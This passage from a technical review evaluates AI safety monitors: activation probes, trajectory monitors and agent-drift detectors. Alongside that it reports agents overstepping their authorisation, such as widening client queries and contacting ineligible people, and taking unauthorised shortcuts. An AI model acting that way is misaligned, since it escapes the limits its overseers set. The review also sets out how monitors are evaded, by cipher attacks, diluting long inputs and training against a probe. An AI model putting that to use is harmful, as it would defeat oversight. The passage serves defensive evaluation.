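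The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent published for an earlier system, but their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073 per cent. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less than the final system. The evidence on serious jailbreaks is also limited. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the production system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage system, a difference that chance could easily explain.

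### Asking for more than one piece of evidence

The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute such errors to the weighting, which concentrates on the highest-scoring position. With this weighting, a probe can learn to react to technical terms that biologists and attackers both use.

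Their alternative trains the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. If one of these windows scores 6 and the other seven score 0, the average is 0.75, whereas if all eight score 2, the average is 2. They also penalise uneven scores, but only in benign exchanges, because a harmful exchange may contain a dangerous request in one place and a follow-up much later. In live use, the probe still uses a moving average, with a = 0.1.

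The requirement for several windows is a loose one, because the windows start one token apart. A single token appears in 16 of them, so one extreme token could raise all eight of the highest. Even so, at an FPR of 1 per cent, the method raised the TPR by 35.55 per cent relative to strong streaming probes, even though the baseline AUROC was already 0.974. He and colleagues report that it still has difficulty with long, legitimate conversations between experts, where technical terms are dense enough to produce a sustained signal. They did not test it against attackers who add harmless text to dilute the signal.

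### TrajGuard

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, follow a distance as the model writes its answer. At each token, a program measures the Mahalanobis distance from the activation to the average benign instruction and subtracts the distance to the average malicious one. The score rises as the activation moves from the benign region towards the malicious one. The program then works as follows:

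1. At each of eight layers, average the scores for the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values.
2. Average the results across the layers and update a moving average.
3. If the moving average stays at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the response.
4. Ask a language model whether the prompt and the partial response are harmful. If they are, stop. If not, reset the moving average and continue.

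The activations for jailbreak prompts often started in the benign region and left it only as the model wrote its answer. Llama-2-7B's activations stayed on the safe side of the threshold for more than 37 tokens on average, while Vicuna-7B's crossed it almost immediately. A filter that checked only the prompt would have missed this movement.

Across 12 kinds of attack on four models, TrajGuard cut the average success rate from 52–75 per cent to 2–10 per cent. It usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, but it took about 86 tokens to stop the slowest kind. A service that displays each token immediately would already have shown the user that text, so the operator may want to hold back the first few sentences until the monitor has checked them.

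Smoothing alone did not make the distance accurate enough. On Vicuna-7B, the monitor wrongly stopped 18.4 per cent of benign prompts without the language-model judge and 1.0 per cent with it. More than half of the benign prompts were the alarming-sounding ones from XSTest, so the rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, without measuring any distance, also gave 1.0 per cent but added 750 milliseconds to each response instead of 190. Measuring the distance mainly saves time by determining when to call the judge.

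The judge also limits what the system can catch. If the judge wrongly accepts a partial response, the reset erases the evidence gathered so far. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with one trained on similar attacks, the success rate of attacks written in cipher fell from 19 to 10 per cent on Mistral-7B.

### Drift from an authorised purpose

With agents, the scores come from actions, and the operator wants to know how far the run has moved from its authorised purpose. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a run as having drifted when the steps so far no longer amount to the task the user delegated, even if every step looks reasonable. For example, an agent told to fix one configuration setting might go on to review all the others.

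The RGE monitor uses a language model to describe each step in a fixed format. A program then computes three deviations, each between 0 and 1, for the agent's role, its goal and the evidence for its claims. All three are 0 when the run matches the task. These deviations measure the run's distance from the authorised task, with coordinates that come from the language model's descriptions instead of an encoder.

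RGE raises an alarm if the combined deviation is large at one step or if a decaying total of the deviations grows too large. An agent monitor needs both rules. A single odd token is usually noise, but an email that sends a credential to an outsider is a complete violation by itself, and a monitor that used only a moving average could miss it.

The tests used 248 runs averaging about eight steps, including 80 benign ones. With the two larger language models, RGE detected runs that departed from the task at a known step with an F1 above 93 per cent on all three benchmarks. It left at least 95.8 per cent of benign runs unflagged, but 80 benign runs are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Pairing a run with a different task nearly always raised the score, with AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.999. This result is more convincing, and it shows that the score depends on the relation between the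 run and its task.

The researchers also argue that single steps carry too little information, because the best of nine single-step measures reached an AUROC of only 0.735. But the test was harsh, because it labelled every step of a drifting run as drift, including the steps before the drift began. If those early steps made up two fifths of the steps in drifting runs, even a perfect single-step detector would score only about 0.8.

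### What the queries show before anything happens

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated an agent at a small asset management firm in Hong Kong. The agent's task was to send quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the data for the main comparison, only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts qualified. A simulated manager then complained that the number was too low, but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

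After three such messages, the agent had widened its database queries beyond the authorised limits in all 15 runs, and in some runs the queries admitted 213 ineligible people. The agent contacted someone out of scope in only 2 runs, so a monitor that checked only the recipients of emails would have missed the widened queries in the other 13. A person reviewing the text of the emails would have missed the problem in all 15, because every message was accurate and well written, including those sent to people out of scope.

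A widened query is a warning sign, but a violation does not always follow. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent looked at the larger list and did not contact anyone ineligible on it. Shutting down all 15 runs would have been excessive, but refusing the query does little harm. When Voroshilov stated the purpose, restricted the search tool, logged the agent's scope and checked each email before it was sent, the agent never contacted an ineligible person and still finished the authorised task in most runs. With only the log and the check on emails, the agent tried to contact ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run and took about twice as many steps.

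The written purpose made a large difference. When the agent's instructions said only that it helped with client communications and reporting, 13 of 15 runs contacted people out of scope, and one reached 220 recipients. The manager sent six messages in those runs. With the purpose stated and the same number of messages, 4 of 15 runs contacted people out of scope, which is a fairer comparison than the 2 of 15 in the paper's summary.

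Voroshilov scored the logged queries and emails against the fields for client status, investor class and consent, and did not measure vector distance. Removing the consent filter changes only a few words of a query, and the study gives no evidence that this would move an embedding far. The study covers one invented firm and mostly one model. Its only author judged the violations alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice.

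*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour more widely. It tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. The most capable models took at least one unauthorised action in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, although for 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one model finished without taking any. The tasks were designed to tempt agents, so these rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use. A program identified violations by checking tool calls against a list, again without using vectors.

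Agents mostly collected unauthorised data in the early and middle parts of a run, and tended to expand the task or carry on too long in the second half. A slow moving average of the distance would be worst at catching the early violations, because it would have had little time to rise. Limits on data access would suit the start of a run better, followed later by checks on whether the task is finished.

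A low drift rate can also mean an agent does very little. When Cao and colleagues ran one Qwen model in a framework that plans before acting, its drift rate fell from 61 to 8 per cent. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent. An operator should measure completed work as well as drift.

*Recursive Governance* applies vector distance to agents by embedding the reasoning an agent writes before each action and comparing it with a stored reference. A large, sustained change is a reason for review, but seeing no change is only weak reassurance, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

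### When the purpose legitimately changes

If a user revises a task, a monitor that always measures distance from the original task will treat a correct response to the revision as drift. Suppose the original task is at 0 on some scale and the user revises it to 4. An agent that follows the revision is 4 units from the original task, while an agent that ignores it has a perfect score of 0. Averaging the two requests puts the reference point at 2, which makes both agents look equally wrong.

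*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep following instructions the user has withdrawn. It represents a task as a set of goals and a revision as an edit that adds, deletes or replaces a goal. Eight models got full marks on 58 to 64 per cent of tasks when the final version of the task came in one message, but on only 18 to 26 per cent when they had to work it out from the conversations with the most revisions.

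Revisions to the request lowered scores much more than the length of the conversation did. On the same tasks, the average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in a long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 in an equally long conversation with revisions. Summarising the history hardly helped, since a summary can preserve both the old request and the new one. In another test, keeping an explicit list of the goals still in force raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467, and supplying the correct list raised it to 0.549.

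A monitor needs a similar list, and mistakes in it will cause false alarms and missed drift. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, an explicit change to the task counts as a new delegation, so RGE works out the requirements again and clears its memory of progress. An operator who uses a moving average should restart it too, or scores measured against the old task will carry over into the new one. RGE does not treat a request for clarification as drift, so it does not penalise an agent for checking what the user wants. Such questions can try a user's patience, and *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests agents on simulated users who have limited patience and whose goals shift during the conversation.

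Only someone with authority should be able to change the reference. The manager in Voroshilov's study kept asking for more recipients but never changed the consent rule, and had no power to change the law behind it. A monitor that updated its reference after every message would have accepted the wider audience as the new task. Copty and colleagues' ranking of sources suggests a way to prevent this. The user can revise the task within the limits of the Intent Profile, but only the organisation can change those limits. Text from a web page or a tool should not change the task or the limits.

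The reference also should not follow the agent's recent behaviour. If each action moves the agent 0.5 units and the monitor compares it only with the previous action, the measured distance is always 0.5. An alarm set at 1 would never go off, even after 20 actions in the same direction had taken the agent 10 units from the authorised task.

Authorisation can also end because the task is finished, which is harder for monitors to detect. RGE's tests included runs in which the agent carried on after finishing, or appeared to check its work without settling anything. Its F1 score on these runs ranged from 0 to 98.4 per cent, with a median of 18.2. It did best on desktop tasks, where a changed setting or saved file shows that the work is done. Answering questions about financial filings or patient records leaves no such sign, so careful checking and pointless continuation look much the same. An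 operator could make the end visible by having the agent submit its answer through a tool that also closes its access to the data.

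## Testing whether the distance tracks intent

A detector can separate harmful prompts from benign ones almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to intent. An operator can look for such reasons with a series of tests, starting with the easiest to run. Detectors often pass one test and fail the next, so a single high AUROC is weak evidence that a detector tracks intent.

### Accidental cues

Llorente-Saguer had to strip final punctuation that appeared on every AdvBench prompt but on only one in a thousand Alpaca prompts. A rule based only on this punctuation would have separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. The directions fitted without it averaged 0.992 on the same datasets, so nobody could have told from AUROC alone which detector depended on one character.

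Removing punctuation only deals with a cue that somebody noticed. To look for others, an operator can compute simple features of each prompt, such as its length, first word, final character and language, and measure the AUROC of each feature alone. Any feature with an AUROC far from 0.5 is a shortcut that the detector could have learned. A second source of prompts can expose cues that nobody thought to list. For example, none of the HarmBench prompts ended in punctuation, so a detector that had learned only to look for a full stop would do no better than chance at separating them from Alpaca.

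Researchers still use the AdvBench and Alpaca pairing. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trains probes on the last token's activation for 300 prompts from each, and finds that the two sets remain easy to tell apart after changes to a model's safety training. It concludes only that the training preserves a distinction between these particular inputs. In any study with this design, a reader should first check how the researchers handled the final punctuation.

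### A classifier that sees only the words

If a classifier trained only on word counts does as well as a probe on the same prompts, the probe's success is no evidence that the activations contribute anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *False Sense of Security*, using probes on models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes classified new prompts from familiar datasets with over 98 per cent accuracy. Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short word sequences, reached 84 to 100 per cent, and more than 95 per cent on most pairs of datasets.

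They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63 to 92 per cent of the rewritten prompts malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the innocent prompts to move them away from the original phrasing, the probes correctly accepted 83 to 100 per cent of them. The paraphrases were supposed to keep the same meaning, so phrasing probably caused most of the false alarms. Alarming words caused others, since the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, which contain such words.

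Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in probing, because other layers and other types of classifier gave similar results. But all of these probes learned from the same kind of data, in which the phrasing typical of malicious prompts seldom appeared in benign ones, so training did not discourage them from relying on phrasing. The paper also found that three of the models, when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models recognise harm better than the probes do, though the comparison used the original prompts, which a classifier based on word counts can also classify well.

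Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Tsatsos put each safe type of prompt in the same group as its unsafe counterpart, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. A probe therefore could not succeed by learning that "kill" usually appears in unsafe requests. The study covers four base models, three of them from the Qwen2.5 series. The text-only classifier used logistic regression, as the probes did, but took sequences of three to five characters as its inputs.

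Tsatsos then trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested it on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 hard benign ones from OR-Bench. The last two columns use the probe's default threshold, an estimated probability of 50 per cent.

| Detector | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC | Toxic prompts flagged | Hard benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
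| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

On XSTest, the probe outscored the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, which is good evidence that the activations contain more than which suspicious words appear in the prompt. Prompt length doesn't explain the advantage, because length alone scored 0.508. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap.

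Wrong labels explain little of the false alarms on hard benign prompts, because the experts who reviewed those prompts for Cui and colleagues flagged only about 3 per cent of them. The probes apparently respond in part to how harmful a prompt sounds. They flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary Alpaca instructions and separated them from the toxic prompts with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. A test whose only benign prompts were everyday requests would therefore have made all four probes look excellent.

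The choice of hard benign prompts depends on the service. For example, He and colleagues use probes to detect requests about weapons, and they test these probes on harmless prompts that contain several biological terms.

### The same threshold on another dataset

A probe can rank prompts from a new dataset well and still put most of them on the wrong side of its threshold. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because these prompts scored lower.

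Part of this gap may come from the prompts used to set the thresholds. The probes had already trained on all of XSTest, and classifiers tend to give more extreme scores to training examples than to new ones. Fresh XSTest prompts might have led to lower thresholds and a smaller gap.

Wang and colleagues found a failure in the same direction. They trained each probe on benign Alpaca instructions and one of two harmful collections, then tested it on other datasets. The probes correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of the benign prompts, but at most 43 per cent of the harmful prompts from AdvBench and at most 31 per cent of those from HarmBench. One probe, on Gemma-3-27B, was 99.4 per cent accurate on familiar data but detected none of the harmful prompts from HarmBench. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so it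 may have learned partly to tell questions from instructions.

These figures are accuracies at one fixed threshold and don't show whether the ranking failed too, so an operator should also calculate AUROC on the new dataset. If AUROC is still high, a new threshold may be enough, but if it has dropped, the operator needs a better detector.

Testing on held-out prompts from the training datasets can't expose either failure, because those prompts reflect the same authors' wording habits as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) does much the same with 13 benchmarks, but compares each left-out set of malicious prompts with the same pool of benign ones. A low score on one benchmark therefore can't be due to harder benign prompts, but all 13 results depend on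 how well the shared pool represents harmless requests.

### The same probe on a successor model

Developers replace their models often, and refitting a detector each time takes labelled prompts and access to activations. Tsatsos therefore applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models built from that base. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model.

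The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A probe's score depends only on how far an activation extends along the probe's weight vector. Suppose that vector is (1, 0), the average safe prompt is at (0, 0) and the average unsafe prompt is at (4, 0). Further training could move the unsafe average to (4, 2.3). This would rotate the direction between the averages by 30°, but they would still score 0 and 4, because the movement was at right angles to the weight vector. If the unsafe average instead moved to (3.46, 2), it would still be 4 units from the safe one and the angle would again be 30°, but the gap between the scores would fall by 13 per cent, to 3.46.

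In the second case, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, where θ is the angle. This predicts 82 to 86 per cent for the distilled models. The probes actually kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a newly trained probe could achieve, so some of the rotation was probably of the first, harmless kind. This conclusion is tentative because it is based on four models and the instruction-tuned successors showed no consistent pattern.

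AUROC also falls slowly as classes move together. If the scores of each class form a bell curve of the same width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Reducing d by 13 per cent lowers AUROC only to 0.87.

The small changes in AUROC also slightly understate the loss from reusing the old probes, because the successors were easier to classify than the base models. On XSTest, the old probes' AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of probes trained afresh on each successor.

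A rotation of 30° does not mean that training has specifically altered the safety signal, because distillation rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

Llorente-Saguer also measured detection at a low false-positive rate in the comparison of smaller base and instruction-tuned models where Gemma-3 was the exception. The table compares each instruction-tuned model's own direction with the direction fitted to its base model.

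| Family | Rotation | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, base direction | TPR at 1% FPR, own direction | TPR at 1% FPR, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.643 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.751 | 0.175 |

For Gemma-3, the old direction caught only 17.5 per cent of harmful prompts despite an AUROC of 0.922, while a new one caught 75.1 per cent. A new threshold would not help, because these rates already use a threshold set on the instruction-tuned model's own scores. Under the bell-curve assumption, the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent is Φ(d − 2.33), so the AUROCs of the new and old directions would give TPRs of about 71 and 37 per cent, a steep fall but a smaller one than actually occurred.

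The angle predicted performance poorly even here. Multiplying Gemma-3's separation by cos 73° predicts an AUROC of about 0.72, far below the measured 0.922. Tsatsos likewise advises auditors to test a transferred probe directly rather than infer its performance from the angle. But that study compares old and new probes by AUROC, and the Gemma-3 result is a reason to measure the TPR at a low FPR before reusing a probe.

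The threshold needs its own check after an update. At their default threshold, the probes in Tsatsos's study flagged 29 to 42 per cent of hard benign prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones, although AUROC had barely moved. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that safety-oriented fine-tuning shifts a fixed threshold's error rates more than a comparable amount of general fine-tuning. Not every update causes trouble, and the FPR stayed within a factor of two between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Still, an operator who has just trained a model to be safer has a particular reason to recalibrate its monitor.

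### Inputs like those in real use

Most of these tests use single prompts of a sentence or two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of longer and more varied inputs. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. The work informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini.

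The researchers trained most of the probes without very long prompts and chose the thresholds on separate validation data. The test set included benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of program code. It also included harmful requests embedded in similar material. The "selected probe" is the design the researchers chose for their later experiments.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
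|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, the simplest probe is only 5 percentage points worse than the best detectors in the table, but those results don't show that it will miss almost every long attack. It misses them because it averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, in a prompt of a million tokens where all the others score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for the harmless text alone.

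Taking the highest value of a moving average avoids this dilution, but a harmless text of a million tokens has many chances to produce one high value. The probe that did this flagged 13.6 per cent of long benign prompts and 75.4 per cent of benign multi-turn conversations about security. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and uses the highest result.

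Training on long inputs also works. Another design, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 87.9 per cent of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3 per cent when trained on long ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn examples. No detector was best under every condition. Kramár and colleagues report wide margins of error, so small differences in the table mean little, but large ones, such as missing 13.7 versus 99.1 per cent of attacks, are unlikely to be due to chance. Inputs optimised against a detector can evade it, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

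An operator therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of input. If 95 per cent of the attacks in a test set are short, the simplest probe misses only about 18 per cent of all attacks, even though it misses nearly all the longer ones.

### Changing the activations

None of the tests so far shows whether the model uses the direction that the probe found. For that, researchers need steering experiments.

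Arditi and colleagues used differences of means to find candidate directions and selected one for its effect on refusal, which supports a claim about what controls the model's behaviour. Llorente-Saguer also used differences of means but selected a direction for how well it separated held-out prompts, which supports a claim about detection. A direction can do well at either task and badly at the other. Llorente-Saguer accepts that the detection results do not identify the model's own mechanism for recognising harm, and Tsatsos reports running no causal test.

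If steering along a direction changes refusals, and steering equally far along random directions does not, then the direction has some influence on refusal. The comparison is needed because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers also need to check that the model still answers ordinary questions, since a broken model would also fail to give useful answers to harmful requests.

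Steering can't show that the score tracks what a user wants, because it changes the model's activations, not the user's purpose. For example, Arditi and colleagues used steering to make a model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, but the user's intent was no more harmful than before. Steering tests how the activations affect the model's behaviour, while a detector of user intent depends on how the user's purpose affects the activations.

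To test whether the user's purpose affects the activations, a researcher has to change the input. The experiment with bombs and bread does this for content. Replacing a harmful object with a harmless one should lower the score a lot, and rephrasing a harmless prompt should leave it about the same. But for the probes that Wang and colleagues trained, rephrasing had a much larger effect than replacing the object. A similar experiment for purpose would change only some reliable evidence about why the person is asking.

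Removing a direction from saved activations is a test that takes less compute than steering. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means from the max-pooled activations of four instruction-tuned models and fitted a new direction to what was left. The new direction's AUROC averaged 0.598 and was close to chance for two of the models, at 0.516 and 0.540. The signal that a linear probe can find in these activations therefore lies mostly along one direction. But the models never ran with that direction removed, so the result is no evidence about how they would have behaved.

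### Training a model against its own probe

If a low score meant a model was behaving well, training the model to lower its score should make it behave better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and a Llama 3 8B model with its refusal mechanism removed.

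At each step, the model wrote answers and a probe gave every token a score z, with positive values indicating harm. The penalty for a token was max(0, 1 + z), so a score of 2 produced a penalty of 3, and a score of −1 or lower produced none. A second penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers on ordinary tasks.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which grades harmfulness from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Training had moved the activations to the permitted side of the boundary without correcting the behaviour. A safe-looking distance from a probe used in training is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

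The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed. Harmfulness dropped substantially, and general ability stayed close to its original level. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, the honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

Some of the reduction in harmfulness came from strange answers. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At most 1 per cent of responses from the selected versions were explicit refusals, and many were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. The penalty discourages certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer is. In the honesty experiment, however, the answers remained coherent.

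The study also tested whether probes could still monitor the models after training. Linear probes fitted from scratch to models trained with updated probes reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The study presents these AUROCs as evidence against a blanket rule that developers should never train models against interpretability tools, which some people support because the models may learn to evade the tools instead of behaving better.

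The results for the new probes are encouraging but limited evidence. The probes were tested on data from the same source as their training data, and the probes in *False Sense of Security* also looked excellent under that condition. The harmfulness examples were existing answers from the BeaverTails dataset. The result shows that the trained models still represented harmful and harmless text differently when they processed it, but a probe might do worse on harmful answers that the trained model wrote itself. An operator who trains a model against a probe should fit a new probe for monitoring and test it on data from another source.

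### What a validation report should contain

- The model version, layer, pooling method and prompt template, or the name and version of the embedding model.
- The source and meaning of the labels, and the AUROC of simple features such as length and final punctuation.
- The results of a text-only classifier on the same prompts, including at least one dataset that played no part in training.
- The TPR and FPR at the threshold the operator will use, with the number of prompts and the uncertainty. The FPR should be separate for everyday requests and hard benign ones.
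- The same rates on new datasets with the threshold unchanged, alongside the AUROC.
- Separate results for long inputs, multi-turn conversations, other languages and known jailbreaks, wherever the service will receive them.
- The results after each model update, and whether anyone trained the model against this detector or a similar one.
- Any steering experiments, with random directions for comparison, and the claim they are meant to support.
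- The conditions that nobody tested.

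## Testing whether distance can apply a policy to an action

A detector that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may still fail to identify which actions an organisation's policies permit. Three policies might apply to the agent that moves its owner's API credential. One authorises it to act for the owner, another requires credentials to go to an approved secrets manager, and a third forbids disclosing them to outsiders. A person applying these policies would ask who is acting and on whose authority, where the credential is going, and whether any condition or exception applies. In four studies published in October 2026, Nguy tested whether a policy could instead be applied by measuring how close its vector is to the action's vector.

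### The case for trying

A program can check rules only against structured facts, but many proposed actions are described in ordinary language. "Put the key in the vault" and "Store all credentials in an approved secrets manager" have almost no words in common, but a good encoder should give them similar vectors. Comparing an action's vector with those of hundreds of stored policies also takes very little time. A graded score might let an agent take an unfamiliar action that fits its policies well, whereas a simple rule would refuse anything it didn't cover. *Semantic Geometry for policy-constrained interpretation* (Phadke, 2025) also proposes a geometric approach, which defines policy constraints on a sphere of vectors of length one.

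Nguy proposed using Euclidean distance to find the policies relevant to an action, cosine to measure whether the action went with or against each policy, and the dot product to measure how serious the consequences were. A separate rule would then determine whether the agent acted, held or escalated the decision for review.

Distance is less reliable for deciding whether a policy permits an action than for finding which policies are relevant to it. The leak involves a credential, a transfer and a recipient, and so do both the policy that allows transfers to the secrets manager and the policy that forbids transfers to outsiders. The leak's vector may well be close to both policies. Exceptions make this harder, because "unless the owner has approved the recipient" adds only a few words to a policy but can reverse the decision.

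### The four studies

Scaling vectors to length one makes the three measures rank pairs identically, so the first study added the original lengths back as separate numbers. Nguy took 720 pairs, each an action and a reference such as a policy, worded each pair in three ways and ran them through three encoders. Nguy then used a classifier to sort the pairs into four groups from this compact score. The minimum improvement, set in advance, was 0.10, but the improvements for the three encoders were only 0.01, 0.06 and 0.02.

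The second study tested the three measurements separately and together on 936 pairs. Euclidean distance gave usable information about proximity, and cosine gave some information about direction, though less with one of the encoders. The raw dot product was a misleading measure of the size of consequences. This is unsurprising, because it depends on the lengths of both vectors, and training an encoder on similarity of meaning doesn't obviously make vectors longer for more damaging actions.

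In the third study, Nguy combined the two measurements that had shown some promise. Each of 1,296 actions came with eight policies. Nguy used Euclidean distance to select which policies to examine, and cosine to classify the action's relation to each one. Depending on the encoder, the system kept 96.8 to 99.8 per cent of the policies that governed the actions and cut the number of policy checks by 52 to 58 per cent. But it chose correctly between acting, holding and escalating only 44.6 to 58.9 per cent of the time.

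The system must have made some of those errors on actions for which it had every governing policy. Even if all eight policies governed every action, losing 3.2 per cent of the governing policies could affect at most about 26 per cent of the actions, but at least 41 per cent of the decisions were wrong.

The fourth study tested each stage separately on 2,304 held-out actions, each with 8, 32 or 128 policies. Some actions had no governing policy, some had one, and others had several that agreed or conflicted. Counting overlapping words, which uses no vectors, was the best method of finding the relevant policies. It found all 2,880 instances of a governing policy, including all 984 that should have blocked an action. It kept a median of 1.5 policies per action for checking, which cut the median number of checks by 97.7 per cent. Cosine retained the governing policies only by keeping a median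 of 32 policies per action, so it may have discarded very little.

Nguy tested interpretation on a separate sample of 3,840 policy-action pairs, so the result did not depend on finding the right policy. A classifier used Euclidean distance, cosine and the dot product to predict whether the policy supported the action, opposed it, was ambiguous or did not govern it. Its F1, averaged over the four classes, was 0.36 with one encoder and 0.49 with the other. Adding cosine and the dot product to Euclidean distance improved F1 by 0.002 and 0.006, far below the preset minimum of 0.03.

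The complete system then applied a fixed rule to the classifier's output:

1. Ignore every policy that the classifier labels as not governing the action.
2. Escalate if no policies remain, or if any remaining label is "ambiguous" or has a probability below 70 per cent.
3. Otherwise, hold if any policy opposes the action, and act if none does.

With both encoders, the system escalated all 2,304 actions.

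### Why zero false permissions was no success

The system escalated all 2,304 actions, so it never allowed one that it should have stopped. Escalation was correct for 840 of them, an accuracy of 36.5 per cent. The agent should have carried out 672 of the others and held back from 792. A program that escalated every action without reading it would have the same accuracy. If each review took five minutes, the 1,464 unnecessary reviews would take 122 hours.

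Nguy also sent every policy to the classifier instead of only those chosen by word overlap, and no decisions changed. One reason is that the word-overlap method had already found every governing policy, so the extra ones contained nothing relevant. The rule also made a change unlikely, because adding policies can't undo an escalation caused by a single doubtful label. Extra policies could have changed the decision only for actions where the classifier had dismissed every policy it received.

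The 70 per cent probability threshold may have caused many of the escalations, since such a high probability would seldom be justified for a classifier this inaccurate. Lowering the threshold would have produced more decisions, but many of them would probably have been wrong. Nguy did not test other thresholds or determine the precise cause.

### Limits of the studies, and of any text

These results are good evidence against one design. The policies were synthetic, and the final study used two encoders and one kind of classifier. The classifier received three numbers for each pair instead of the full vectors. A vector might record the recipient in some of its entries, but a distance combines the differences across all of them, so differences in phrasing can mask a change of recipient. A stronger classifier given both full vectors might do better.

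The work is also a preprint by a single author. Nguy's interest in the related patents would more naturally favour a positive result, so it gives little reason to doubt the negative one. It gives more reason to be cautious about Nguy's proposed successor, a "consequence graph" that would connect the actor and authority to conditions, exceptions and the changes an action would cause. None of the four studies tested this graph.

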